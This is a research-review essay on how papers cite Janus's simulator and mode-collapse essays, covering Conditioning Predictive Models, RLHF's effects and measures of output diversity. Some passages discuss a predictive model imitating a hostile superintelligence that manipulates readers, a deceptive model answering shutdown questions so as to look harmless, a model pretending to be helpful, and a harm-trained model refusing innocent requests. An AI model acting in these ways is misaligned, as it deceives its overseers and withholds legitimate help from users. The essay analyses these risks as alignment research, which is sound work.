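The main danger in the plan is that the most likely author may not be human. Hubinger and colleagues also use chess to explain this. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Asking for better output therefore makes the model more likely to imitate an AI system, which might try to manipulate its readers.

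A little arithmetic shows how fast this risk can grow. Let *a* be the probability, according to the model, that a hostile superintelligence already exists, and assume that it would arrange for the requested text to appear. Let *h* be the probability that people would produce the text if no such AI existed. Once the text has appeared, the probability that the AI is behind it is

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*)

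If *a* is one in a thousand and people had a 10% chance of producing the text, the probability that the AI is behind it is about 1%. That probability rises to 50% if people had a one in a thousand chance, and to 99% if they had a one in a hundred thousand chance. These invented numbers illustrate why requesting a complete solution to alignment by next year could be more dangerous than making a modest request.

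According to the thesis, a model can't simulate an agent more capable than itself, so its imitation of a superintelligence would be poor. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a poor imitation could still do harm. We wouldn't trust a researcher who was trying hard to act like a hostile superintelligence, even though the researcher is only human.

They consider several remedies:

- **Describe a world with slower AI progress.** The prompt could report a disaster at the factories that make computer chips, or even a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. This makes it less likely that somebody builds a dangerous AI later. It can't push the risk below *a*, because an AI that already exists could have faked the news reports too.
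- **Split the work into many short runs.** Each run then asks for something fairly likely. But if every run has an independent probability *p* of imitating a deceptive AI, we should expect to meet one after about 1/*p* runs. Nor can the user feed the results of one run into the next, since a year of research that appears overnight is itself suspicious.
- **Remove AI-written text from the training data.** The model might then learn that its camera never records AI output. A hostile AI could get around this by persuading people to write what it wants.

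They conclude that conditioning can work only up to the level of capability that some group of humans could plausibly reach. Even below that level, the approach is awkwardly circular, because predictions of the future are safest if dangerous AI was unlikely to exist in it anyway. The remedies are attempts to make dangerous AI less likely in the predicted future.

### Which steps need the thesis

| Step in the argument | What happens if the thesis is false |
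|---|---|
| Training rewards accurate prediction of what the "camera" records | It stands, as a description of the training task |
| Prediction is simple enough that training may well produce a real predictor | It stands, because it rests on a separate argument about complexity |
| A prompt can bring out a careful and honest researcher | It fails if all the model's characters share some unwanted goal |
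| The imitated researcher can be as skilled as the model allows | It fails if simulated characters always fall well short of the model's own ability |
| A request for superhuman work may bring out a hostile AI | It weakens, because a model that couldn't simulate hostile agents wouldn't pose this danger |

The thesis thus supports both the plan and the main objection to it, but the objection requires a stronger version. The plan requires only that a model can imitate people, and the training text has many examples of them. The objection requires that it can also imitate a superintelligence, of which the text may contain no examples. Someone could therefore accept the thesis for ordinary authors and doubt it for superintelligent ones. Hubinger and colleagues answer that the model needs only to represent the possibility of such an AI and guess how it would behave, as any human novelist can.

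The paper cites the simulator thesis as a premise. Without it, the paper would lose its first reason for hope, and the long discussion of how to choose conditions would lose much of its purpose. Hubinger and colleagues give their own account of the difficulties in steering a predictor, but they judge that the thesis "seems basically right" without testing it.

### How far the paper follows the essay

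Hubinger and colleagues reject the idea that a language model simulates just one actor at a time, such as the author of a text. They argue that people's behaviour depends on their surroundings, so a capable model has to represent those surroundings too. Janus doesn't hold the single-actor view in *Simulators* either. The essay describes GPT as copying the behaviour of a whole universe instead of a single demonstrator, and points out that several characters can be active in the same scene.

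Hubinger and colleagues picture a model with internal states that stand for parts of the world, including parts that no text mentions directly. They expect it to simulate a writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events. In the forum dispute, defenders of *Simulators* said that the essay made no such claim about the inside of the network. Evidence about how networks work could therefore count against the paper but not against the essay as its defenders read it.

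Hubinger and colleagues also differ from Janus on asking a model for research from the future. Janus discusses a prompt that asks for a solution to alignment from 2,000 years ahead, and considers it a poor use of a model with limited abilities. Janus thinks it would be better to have the model work through the process of finding a solution than to request a finished one. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with whether the model would predict the future at all, and which AI systems that future would contain.

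The paper reports a small, preliminary test of the first question, which asked text-davinci-002 whether newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, as if text from the future had to be fiction. But it sometimes accepted an article again when the date was 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York dated July, so it may not be using dates in any consistent way.

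### Authors who read each other's drafts

In *Simulators*, Janus thanks Evan Hubinger and Johannes Treutlein for feedback on drafts and lists recent posts on conditioning by them and Adam Jermyn. Four months later, all three were co-authors of *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Hubinger and his co-authors thank Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who later wrote the role-play paper with Shanahan, and credit them with a method for labelling training text with its date and web address.

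So the citation isn't an independent endorsement. In a count of papers that accept the thesis, this one deserves less weight than a paper by researchers who first read the essay after it was published. Agreement from a second group is useful because that group might have disagreed, which is less likely when the two groups have already discussed the idea.

The closeness doesn't make the thesis wrong or the citation improper. People who work on a narrow problem tend to read each other's drafts, and someone thanked for feedback may not have agreed with the result. Hubinger and colleagues had also published on conditioning before the essay appeared, so they didn't get the whole approach from Janus.

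Independence also matters less here because the simulator thesis is an argument, and a reader can check its steps without trusting anyone. If Janus had instead reported an experiment that nobody else could repeat, we would want to hear from people with no connection to it. Even with an argument, people who often talk to each other may still overlook the same objection.

### "Taming Simulators": a stronger claim

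Bereska and Gavves, of the University of Amsterdam, have no such documented tie to Janus. They presented their short position paper, *Taming Simulators* (2023), at a summer symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They argue that GPTs are "simulator world models" and that alignment research should therefore pay more attention to the characters a model generates.

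For that central claim, the paper cites two forum posts that Janus co-wrote, *Cyborgism* and an introduction to a seminar series on simulators. It cites *Simulators* too, but not for this claim. The paper may be independent of Janus, but its sources are not, so adding up the citations would make the support look broader than it is.

Bereska and Gavves cite *Simulators* for the prediction orthogonality thesis, which they call a hypothesis. They repeat Janus's wording almost exactly but leave out its limit on the simulated agent's skill. In their version a model can simulate agents with "any degree of optimality", which would allow a weak chess model to play like a grandmaster. The paper doesn't seem to rely on this stronger version, so they may just have shortened the quotation. But someone who knows the thesis only from this paper would get a stronger claim than Janus made, and one that is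 almost certainly false.

Bereska and Gavves use the simulator thesis to explain how a model without goals of its own can produce characters that have them. In their example, a model writing an adventure story invents enemies for the hero. The enemies make the story more typical, which serves the model's prediction objective but works against the hero's goals. Bereska and Gavves then use the thesis as a premise in arguing that simulated agents could be dangerous if they were powerful enough.

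Bereska and Gavves's "simulator hypothesis" is a stronger claim than the one the essay's defenders read in it. The hypothesis is that a text predictor will simulate the causal processes behind the text if developers optimise it strongly enough. To predict a conversation, for instance, a model may need to simulate the thoughts of the people talking. The forum reviewer used the hash example to attack a claim close to this one, and Bereska and Gavves don't discuss that kind of case.

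They then rely on the hypothesis in their vision of the future, suggesting that language models could be a basis for "cognitive emulations" because the models already simulate human cognitive functions. These emulations would reproduce human reasoning without copying the biology of the brain. The argument fails if a model matches the text that people write without simulating those functions.

Their evidence that a character might escape its simulation is also weak. They point to a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. The case shows that a chatbot can persuade a person of something, which is a real risk, but the chatbot didn't escape its simulation.

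### A framework for linguists

Milička's *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) is written for quantitative linguists, who study texts by measuring and counting. Milička, who works at the Institute of the Czech National Corpus at Charles University, explicitly bases his framework on Janus's essay, as refined in the role-play paper.

Milička adopts the distinction between the model and the characters it produces, and draws consequences for research methods, but doesn't state the prediction orthogonality thesis. In his view, saying that language models can do something means that researchers have found a character based on the model that can do it, while saying that they can't means only that researchers have failed to find one. He advises against treating repeated answers to one prompt as independent data, and recommends using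 many characters and settings instead.

This makes the essay a premise, which is useful because it gives researchers a reason not to judge a model by a single prompt. But if every failure might be the fault of the character, no experiment can show that a model lacks an ability. Milička accepts something like this, and suggests that general negative claims about models will need reasoned proof instead of experiments. Yet he also calls the framework "nascent" and says that researchers must test it empirically. To do that, they would first have to decide which results would count against it.

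In earlier work that bears on part of the thesis, he and several colleagues had models play characters of different cognitive ability, and reported that models can play down their abilities to fit the character. This matches the beginner in the chess example, but it doesn't show how close a simulated expert can come to the limit of the model's abilities.

Milička avoids the word "simulacra", which he considers derogatory, and writes instead about entities and the substrate they run on. In his acknowledgements, he credits several pseudonymous accounts on X, mainly Janus's, with influencing his ideas.

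### What reinforcement learning does to the premise

The simulator thesis applies to models whose objective is prediction. These authors disagree about whether it also applies to chatbots, which depends on what later training did to that objective.

Hubinger and colleagues call one possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. On this hypothesis, RLHF leaves the model a predictor and works like a very long prompt, so that the model behaves as if it had learned that a helpful author wrote the text. They consider this "plausible, but uncertain". The best argument for it is a mathematical result by Tomek Korbak and Ethan Perez about RLHF with a penalty for straying from the starting model. In the ideal case, the training gives each output *x* a new probability

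*p*_new(*x*) ∝ *p*_old(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

where *r* is the score from the rating model and β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as updating a belief on new evidence. In the earlier example with the garden, "cat" scored 1.0 and the other words 0.9. With β = 0.1, "cat" rises from 0.50 to 0.73, "dog" falls to 0.13, and "fox" and "hen" fall to 0.07 each. "Dog" is still twice as likely as "fox", so the model has kept what it knew about them. Real fine-tuned models stray from this ideal, and Hubinger and colleagues cite *Mysteries of mode collapse* on that point.

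They describe two ways in which RLHF could turn a predictor into an agent. A base model needs some planning machinery to predict people who plan. Training for helpfulness might keep that machinery, discard the rest of the imitation and use the planning to choose the model's own output. Alternatively, imitating one particular helpful author may be so complicated to represent that training finds something simpler, an agent with its own goal that works out what the raters want and supplies it. Even if the model remains a predictor, high scores don't show whether it is predicting an honest assistant or an AI pretending to be helpful, because both could get the same ratings.

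Bereska and Gavves say that RLHF creates an agent on top of GPT, and they don't count GPT-4 as a GPT, because its developers fine-tuned it. Their simulator claims therefore cover only the original predictive model. Milička also applies the distinction between the model and the entities it produces to fine-tuned models. He treats the polite assistant as one more of these entities, although he notes that it appears regardless of the text the researcher supplies.

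Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding models for correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The premise looks weaker for these models. The case for calling an RLHF model a predictor relies on training that keeps it close to the predictive model it started from, but a reward for correct answers doesn't require a solution to resemble anything a person would write. Janus's argument that training never scores a model on the consequences of its output also no longer applies, because rewarding correct solutions scores those consequences. A paper that cites *Simulators* for a claim about such a model would need separate evidence that the model still behaves as a predictor.

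Hubinger and colleagues suggest one way to test whether a model is just predicting a human. Researchers could ask it what it would do if people wanted to shut it down, or whether it wants money, and compare its answers with those of humans. Answers much more goal-directed than a typical person's would be some evidence that the model is doing something else. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because the model might be imitating an unusually driven character, and a deceptive model could give answers that made it look harmless.

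## What the mode collapse essay observed, and its correction

Hubinger and colleagues cited *Mysteries of mode collapse* for a fact about fine-tuned models. The essay is almost entirely observations of OpenAI models current in 2022, mainly davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Janus used both through OpenAI's API.

### Are bugs real?

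Janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" several times at a temperature of 1 and got almost the same answer each time: there is no one answer to the question, and individuals must decide for themselves. The model often gave the next token a probability above 99%, while davinci's continuations of the same prompt varied far more. The question "Are AIs real?" produced nearly the same template.

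Janus first suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to answer controversial questions without offending anybody, since "Are bugs real?" looks a little like such a question. But the same narrowing appeared when Janus had the model continue a fictional "greentext", a story told in the short, clipped lines used on the website 4chan. The story was about a lawyer hired by Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, to represent a chatbot he thought was sentient. In almost every continuation, the narrator soon walked out. OpenAI's training examples probably included few stories like this, so Janus concluded that the narrowing extends to text unlike those examples.

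The question about bugs showed milder mode collapse than the essay suggests. One reader reran it and reported in the comments that the answer began with "Yes" 38% of the time and with "There", which usually led to a hedged reply, 36% of the time. About half of all answers simply said that bugs are real, and asking for a clear and concise answer raised the share of straight answers above 95%. Another reader had expected, based on the essay, that the hedged reply would appear about 90% of the time. The essay is therefore good evidence that the model gave the stock answer, but not of how often it did.

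Low variety also isn't always a fault. A commenter pointed out that if a model's information makes a claim 80% likely, users would rather read "Probably" every time than "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time. That defence works for factual questions, but not for stories or random numbers.

### A favourite random number

Janus asked davinci and text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100 and supplied the start of the reply, so that the next token had to be the number. davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight peak at 42. text-davinci-002 had a much higher peak, at 97.

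People are also bad at choosing random numbers, so a model that imitates a person should be somewhat biased. Janus therefore wrote prompts in which somebody reports the roll of a fair die rather than choosing a number. On these prompts, text-davinci-002 gave the highest number the most probability. When a reader repeated the test with a six-sided die, the model gave six a probability of more than 73%.

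Across many prompts, text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%, so the bias ranged from mild to severe. Entropy over 101 equally likely numbers is 6.66 bits. If one number has 10% and the others share the rest evenly, entropy falls only to 6.45 bits, but at 70% it falls to 2.87.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected mode collapse. When Janus had text-davinci-002 imitate a Python session, the model's probabilities became fairly even, more so than davinci's. Putting the same code inside a chat evened them out much less. Prompts that looked like questions or instructions were the most likely to cause mode collapse.

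Janus doubted that anybody had rewarded the model for saying 97. A commenter suggested that the bias could arise anyway because raters score one answer at a time. A rater who sees "97" can't tell whether the model gives that number once in a hundred tries or every time, so variety earns no reward and little stops the model from settling on one number.

### Why Janus rejected the temperature explanation

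Several people asked Janus whether the further training had simply lowered the model's temperature. If so, a user could reverse the change by raising the temperature.

Janus tried raising the temperature on the question about bugs. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon became gibberish, but they followed the usual template until the first nonsense word. No setting in between produced the varied, sensible answers that a base model gives.

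Suppose, for example, that the template's next word has a probability of 99.909%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.09%, and 50,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.001%.

| Temperature | Template word | Ten sensible alternatives | 50,000 nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 98% | 1% | under 1% |
| 1.9 | 68% | 5% | 27% |

A higher temperature raises the probability of every unlikely token, and most unlikely tokens are nonsense. By the time the sensible alternatives have a noticeable probability, nonsense is five times as likely, and a 50-token text will almost certainly contain some.

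Janus also had a more general argument. If *q* stands for the old probabilities and *p* for the new ones, a change of temperature obeys

log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = (1/T) · log(*q*ᵢ/*q*ⱼ)

for every pair of tokens *i* and *j*. It stretches or shrinks all the gaps by the same factor and never changes which token is likelier. But text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's, apart from a shared liking for 42. The gap between the top token and the rest was also sharper than Janus could have produced by cooling the base model. Undoing the change would take knowledge of what the probabilities ought to have been.

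In a footnote, Janus acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. text-davinci-002 probably started from code-davinci-002, a later base model than davinci, so some differences between text-davinci-002 and davinci could come from the base model. Janus checked this for the random numbers and found that code-davinci-002's predictions were usually close to davinci's. The essay gives no such check for the other examples.

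### Altered sentences and the same ending

The model's behaviour over whole passages convinced Janus most. Janus took the model's answer to a variation of the question about bugs, changed some words, and let the model continue from there at temperature zero.

In the first test, Janus replaced a single word in the opening sentence. The model wrote a new middle that fitted the change and then reached almost the same conclusion. In the second, Janus inserted a claim that people who believe in bugs naively mistake shadows for substance, and the final sentence still matched the original word for word. After several more changes, one answer reached a different conclusion, that bugs are probably real, but the model still gave very high probabilities to the tokens it chose.

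Janus calls such an ending an attractor, a term from dynamical systems for a state that a system reaches from many starting points. The bottom of a bowl, for example, is an attractor for a marble dropped anywhere inside it. Janus had found no corresponding attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures.

This is suggestive, but it's the least controlled of the observations. Janus chose the changes by hand and doesn't report how many they tried. An answer that opens by saying there is no single answer may well end by leaving the matter to the reader, regardless of which person or model writes it. A stronger test would make the same changes to a set of passages and count how often each model returned to its original ending.

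### How OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002

The essay's first title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. This was an easy assumption to make, because in January 2022 OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* had introduced the InstructGPT models, named RLHF as the core technique behind them, and announced that they were now the default on the API. The research paper on the method, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, also has human feedback in its title.

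In a footnote to the announcement, however, OpenAI said it had trained the API models on the same human feedback data, but with a "similar but slightly different training method" that it promised to describe later.

Janus heard from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF, and published a correction on 19 November 2022, eleven days after the essay. OpenAI published the details later that month in an index of its models, and Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* summarises those details. OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had written and on model outputs that people had rated 7 out of 7. It used RLHF for the successor, text-davinci-003.

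Supervised fine-tuning could have caused mode collapse here because it trains a model to match the frequencies in its examples, and raters had already filtered those examples. Repeated filtering can have much the same effect as a reward. Suppose a model gives hedged and direct answers equally often, and that 90% of the hedged answers but only 30% of the direct ones get the top mark. Hedged answers then make up 75% of the new training set, and a model that matches it perfectly will hedge 75% of the time. If the developers collect and filter that model's answers in the same way, the next model will hedge 90% of the time, and the one after that 96%.

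RLHF may also have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, told a forum reader that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF and already gave stock answers, text-davinci-002 could have learned to give them too by training on those outputs. Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

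### What Janus withdrew and what they kept

Janus changed the title, added a correction at the top and left the rest of the text unchanged. The correction asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the essay named RLHF as text-davinci-002's training. Janus could not remember how they had come to treat a guess as fact. For months they had told dozens of people that the model's odd behaviour was an effect of RLHF, and nobody had contradicted them. The essay thanks people at OpenAI and Anthropic for discussions, so even talking to well-placed people was not enough to verify its central claim. The LessWrong moderator who had featured the essay later wrote that they probably wouldn't have featured it if they had known about the error.

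Janus still thought that RLHF can cause mode collapse. The essay gives two examples from other models, both of which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning.

The first is a model that summarised posts from an online advice forum. OpenAI researchers deliberately over-trained it against a model of human ratings and published samples in an appendix to a paper on summarisation. Its summaries all followed one template, complete with misspellings such as "postponees". The second is an anecdote that Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, told Janus. A team there had accidentally over-trained a model against a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever fiction the model was given, it continued the text until it reached a wedding party. At least once, it ended the original story and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

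Both examples show that reinforcement learning can drastically narrow a model's output, but they are extreme cases because training had gone past the point where a higher score meant better text. The wedding story is also second-hand, and its reward measured cheerfulness rather than predicting how people would rate answers. Only the summariser is clearly a case of RLHF, and a paper that needs that example can cite the OpenAI researchers directly.

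The correction leaves the essay's observations intact but weakens one of its explanations, though Janus thought it affected little besides the title. In text-davinci-002, different prompts led to different attractors, whereas in the wedding model every prompt led to the same one. Janus suggested that RLHF first creates many attractors, which merge into one as training continues. This treats the two models as an early and a late stage of the same process. According to the correction, they were trained in different ways, so comparing them no longer supports the suggestion.

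### The re-test with an RLHF model

The release of text-davinci-003 made a direct comparison possible. In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture, where Janus had written the essay, published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, which compared code-davinci-002 (base model), text-davinci-002 (supervised fine-tuning) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF). They had first used davinci as the base model and switched after readers pointed out the mistake.

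The researchers measured the entropy of the next token over the numbers from 0 to 100. Models can also put probability on other tokens, and the API didn't report all of them, so the researchers drew bars to show how high the entropy could be if the model had spread the rest of its probability evenly. They used two of Janus's prompts, a new request for a number "uniformly at random", and two prompts that imitated a Python session and a command-line session.

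On Janus's first prompt, text-davinci-002 again collapsed to 97, but text-davinci-003 did not. Across four of the prompts, the researchers saw no consistent tendency for the base model to have the highest entropy, and it had the lowest on the request for a uniformly random number. They considered this last result weaker than they had hoped, because text-davinci-002 did not seem to answer that prompt with a number in the range. The author added in the comments that, unlike davinci, code-davinci-002 never had starkly the lowest entropy.

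They also gave the lawyer story to davinci, the base model. In six of ten continuations the narrator left, three repeated endlessly, and one did neither. Leaving was evidently a natural way for the story to go, and not a product of fine-tuning. However, the researchers put the base model at a disadvantage by running the test at a temperature of 0.3. At that temperature, a continuation that is twice as likely as another becomes about ten times as likely, so even a varied model will repeat itself. A comparison at a temperature of 1 would have been fairer.

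The researchers attributed their results to the penalty for straying from the starting model, which RLHF usually includes and ordinary supervised fine-tuning often doesn't. They showed that the penalty limits how far the entropy can change, but warned that the limit might be too loose to matter in practice. In a comment, the author recalled that an Anthropic paper had found the penalty might be irrelevant, which counts against this explanation.

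Another of their inferences seems wrong. They reasoned that outputs from RLHF models probably didn't cause the collapse of text-davinci-002, because text-davinci-003 didn't collapse. But OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on outputs from earlier models, and text-davinci-003 came later, so we can't infer much from its behaviour about the models that supplied those outputs.

The most serious objection is that entropy over the next token could easily fail to reflect how narrow a model's output is. One commenter spent an evening writing Japanese-style verse with both models and found the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, clearly narrower. It produced only greeting-card sentiment, while text-davinci-002 readily changed topics and forms. Suppose a story has ten places where the model chooses between two equally likely wordings. Each choice has a full bit of entropy, and together they give 1,024 different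 texts, but all of those texts could still end with a wedding.

The commenter suggested comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The person who ran the re-test had already tried this with an OpenAI model and abandoned it because similar texts got embeddings that were far apart. So the re-test is fairly good evidence that RLHF doesn't always narrow the choice of a number, but very little evidence about poems or stories.

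The researchers stressed that they had tried only a few prompts. After they wrote their post, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that RLHF had made that model's probabilities less accurate, and they added a note accepting this as a case of RLHF lowering entropy. They still thought mode collapse was less clear-cut than forum readers believed, and they knew of no strong argument that RLHF causes more of it than other fine-tuning does.

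### What a paper can cite the essay for

| Statement | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 gave near-identical answers to some open prompts | Supported by examples | Unchanged |
| Raising the temperature did not restore its variety | Supported for the prompt Janus tried | Unchanged |
| RLHF caused text-davinci-002's mode collapse | Assumed, never tested | False as a statement about its direct training |
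| Heavy reinforcement learning can narrow output | Supported by the summariser and the wedding anecdote | Unchanged |
| RLHF narrows output more than supervised fine-tuning does | No comparison | No comparison, and the re-test found the reverse on one prompt |

The third row is the one to watch for in later papers, since a paper that cites the essay for "RLHF reduces diversity" may be making a true claim but citing the wrong evidence for it. Better evidence came later. For example, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures how diversity changes at each step of training. Outsiders can no longer repeat Janus's comparison, because OpenAI scheduled davinci and its other old completion models for retirement on 4 January 2024, according to ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023).

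Hubinger and colleagues cited the essay after the correction, to support the point that real models stray from the mathematical ideal of RLHF, in which training only reweights what the base model would have written. text-davinci-002 isn't evidence of this, because OpenAI didn't train it with RLHF. The summariser is more relevant, but narrow output alone doesn't prove a departure from the ideal. In the garden example, the ideal formula gives "cat" a probability of 0.73 when the penalty strength β is 0.1, and more than 0.99 when β is 0.01.

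## Papers on lost output diversity: from the essay to measurements

Hubinger and colleagues cite the mode collapse essay in a short passage about reinforcement learning. They write that models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning often show mode collapse, and they call this difference from base models "pretty well-understood". Their paper is dated 19 January 2023, two months after Janus's correction, and its reference list gives the essay's new title, without "due to RLHF", so they had probably seen the corrected version.

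Other researchers have since measured the loss of variety. Their papers credit other work for noticing it, and one claims to be the first to report it.

### What the essay's remaining examples support

The essay is an odd source to cite for calling something well understood, because Janus called the phenomenon a mystery in the title and left the planned section on hypotheses in a draft. But it does offer examples, and two of them, the over-trained summariser and the model that steered every story to a wedding, still count as cases of reinforcement learning after the correction.

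Both fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition, in which a model that has found one way of getting a high reward gets stuck there and doesn't explore others that might be equally good. However, they say that fine-tuned models *often* do this. Two models that OpenAI had trained too far can show that it happens, but not how common it is.

The essay's main model, text-davinci-002, may be more relevant than the correction suggests. Elsewhere in their paper, Hubinger and colleagues judge FeedME, the method OpenAI used to train the model, to be "essentially the same as just doing the RL update directly". If they are right, text-davinci-002 is a fair example of what happens when developers reward some outputs over others. The earlier example of repeated filtering, in which hedged answers rose from 50% to 96%, somewhat supports this view.

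Hubinger and colleagues cite the essay as evidence that mode collapse occurs. They then take mode collapse as a sign that real models depart from the mathematical ideal of RLHF, and suggest that they may also depart from it in more dangerous ways. The essay doesn't support this inference, but little depends on it, because they call the phenomenon only "suggestive".

They add an example from a paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model trained to avoid harm might refuse even innocent requests. This example doesn't depend on the essay, but it illustrates something slightly different from lost diversity. A model that refuses harmless requests has settled on a bad answer rather than on one of many valid ones, and it could still word its refusals in many ways.

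### The direction of the KL divergence

The paper's own explanation of mode collapse doesn't depend on the essay. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The result depends on which distribution comes first. If *H* is the distribution of text that people write and *M* is the model's, the two versions are

D(*H* ‖ *M*) = Σ *H* log(*H*/*M*)

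D(*M* ‖ *H*) = Σ *M* log(*M*/*H*)

Next-token training minimises the first version, the mismatch term in Janus's simulation objective. This version penalises a model heavily for giving a very low probability to something people write, and much less for sometimes writing things nobody would write.

According to Hubinger and colleagues, RLHF is more like the second version if we think of human approval as measuring how likely a person would be to write the text. It then penalizes the model heavily for writing text that people would hardly ever write, and much less for leaving out text they often write.

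Suppose people end a story with a wedding 50% of the time, a shipwreck 49.9% of the time and gibberish 0.1% of the time. A broad model gives these endings probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. A narrow model gives them 98%, 1.9% and 0.1%. The table shows each model's divergence from human text, where lower is better.

| Measure | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| D(*H* ‖ *M*), as in next-token training | 0.22 | 1.29 |
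| D(*M* ‖ *H*), as in the account of RLHF | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The broad model scores better on the first measure, even though a fifth of its endings are gibberish. The narrow model almost never writes about shipwrecks but scores better on the second measure.

Both measures are zero if the model matches human text exactly, so the direction matters only when it doesn't. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting their claim to models that have not reached that ideal. They make a bigger assumption when they compare approval with probability, because raters may approve of a polite, neatly organised answer that very few people would write.

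The comparison may also understate the pressure on a model to narrow its output. We can rewrite the second measure as

D(*M* ‖ *H*) = −Σ *M* log *H* − (entropy of *M*)

The entropy term favours variety. Training that only maximised approval would lack this term and push the model towards the single text that raters liked best.

Hubinger and colleagues don't think safety researchers need to work on mode collapse, because companies have their own reasons to fix it. They even suggest that mode collapse could be useful. Their plan requires a model that predicts people, and a model that spreads its probability very widely will often write things no person would say. But the over-trained summariser in the essay had extremely narrow output and still wrote non-words such as "postponees". Narrowing a model's output keeps it close to human writing only if the reward favours human writing.

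### A survey that cites other papers

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) also discusses mode collapse, but its reference list doesn't include the essay. The paper classifies mode collapse as a tractable problem, which developers could solve by improving RLHF, rather than a fundamental one, which would require a different method.

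They cite four papers for the claim that reinforcement learning makes a model's samples less diverse: Khalifa et al., Perez et al., Glaese et al. and Go et al. Khalifa et al. dates from 2021 and Perez et al. from February 2022, so researchers had reported the effect before Janus wrote about it. These papers would also have been a stronger source for the sentence in *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

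Casper and colleagues cite Alignment Forum posts by Paul Christiano and Alexander Turner, so they don't avoid forum posts in general. At least one person who gave them feedback, Adam Jermyn, knew the essay, since he had co-written *Conditioning Predictive Models*. We can't tell whether they considered citing the essay, but the survey is no worse without it.

Their paragraph combines the loss of diversity with two other findings, and the three need not occur together. OpenAI reported that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Santurkar and colleagues found that models with RLHF expressed a narrow range of political views. A model could be badly calibrated on exam questions and still write varied stories, so the calibration result is only indirect evidence about variety.

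Casper and colleagues are more cautious than Hubinger and colleagues about the cause of mode collapse. They say it is "plausibly due in part" to the change of objective from prediction to reward, and cite a paper by Song and colleagues on reward collapse.

They also point out that low variety can be desirable, and give almost the same example as the commenter on the essay who preferred a steady "probably" to a mixture of "yes" and "no". Anyone thinking about the problem could come up with this example, so the resemblance doesn't show that the survey borrowed it.

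### Early measurements

Two early studies examined larger collections of text instead of single examples. Both are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since changed their models and training.

The first is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by Kirk and colleagues (2023). It distinguishes between variety per input, which is how much a model's answers to one prompt differ, and variety across inputs, which is how much its answers to different prompts differ. RLHF reduced both, according to the summary by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

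This distinction helps to sort the essay's examples. When text-davinci-002 kept giving the same answer to "Are bugs real?", it lacked variety per input. The wedding model lacked variety across inputs, because it steered every story to a wedding. A model could have only one of these faults, for example if it always answered a given question the same way but gave a different answer to each question.

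The second study, *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024), tests variety across inputs. Hamilton had three OpenAI models write 4,374 short stories at a temperature of 1. The prompts described an author's education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, named an audience, and asked for a story, a folktale or a political allegory. Each of these six features had three settings, one of which was usually "unspecified", and the instruction was phrased in two ways. Each model therefore wrote 3⁶ × 2 = 1,458 stories, one for every combination. If a model can take on many authors, its stories should change with the author in the prompt.

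The three models had different amounts of further training:

- **davinci-instruct-beta** had only supervised training to follow instructions.
- **text-davinci-003** had RLHF as well.
- **gpt-3.5-turbo**, which ran the free version of ChatGPT, had additional training for conversation.

Hamilton used the program BERTopic to group stories that shared vocabulary. It found no coherent topic for most stories by the two older models. It found many more topics in the stories by gpt-3.5-turbo, including one characterised by the words "kofi, tree, village, man". More topics meant more repetition, because the program identifies a topic only when several stories resemble each other. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary also recurred in the stories by gpt-3.5-turbo, regardless of the author Hamilton had asked for.

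Hamilton suspects that too much alignment training caused the repetition, but the study can't establish this because it didn't include a base model and the three models differed in more than how much alignment training they had. The results also don't fit the simple explanation that RLHF causes mode collapse, because text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF and mostly didn't have the problem. Hamilton writes in the abstract that mode collapse increased with each successive version, but the clearest difference is between gpt-3.5-turbo and the other two. The evidence for that difference is a plot of topics and a manual reading of the stories, with no overall measure of diversity.

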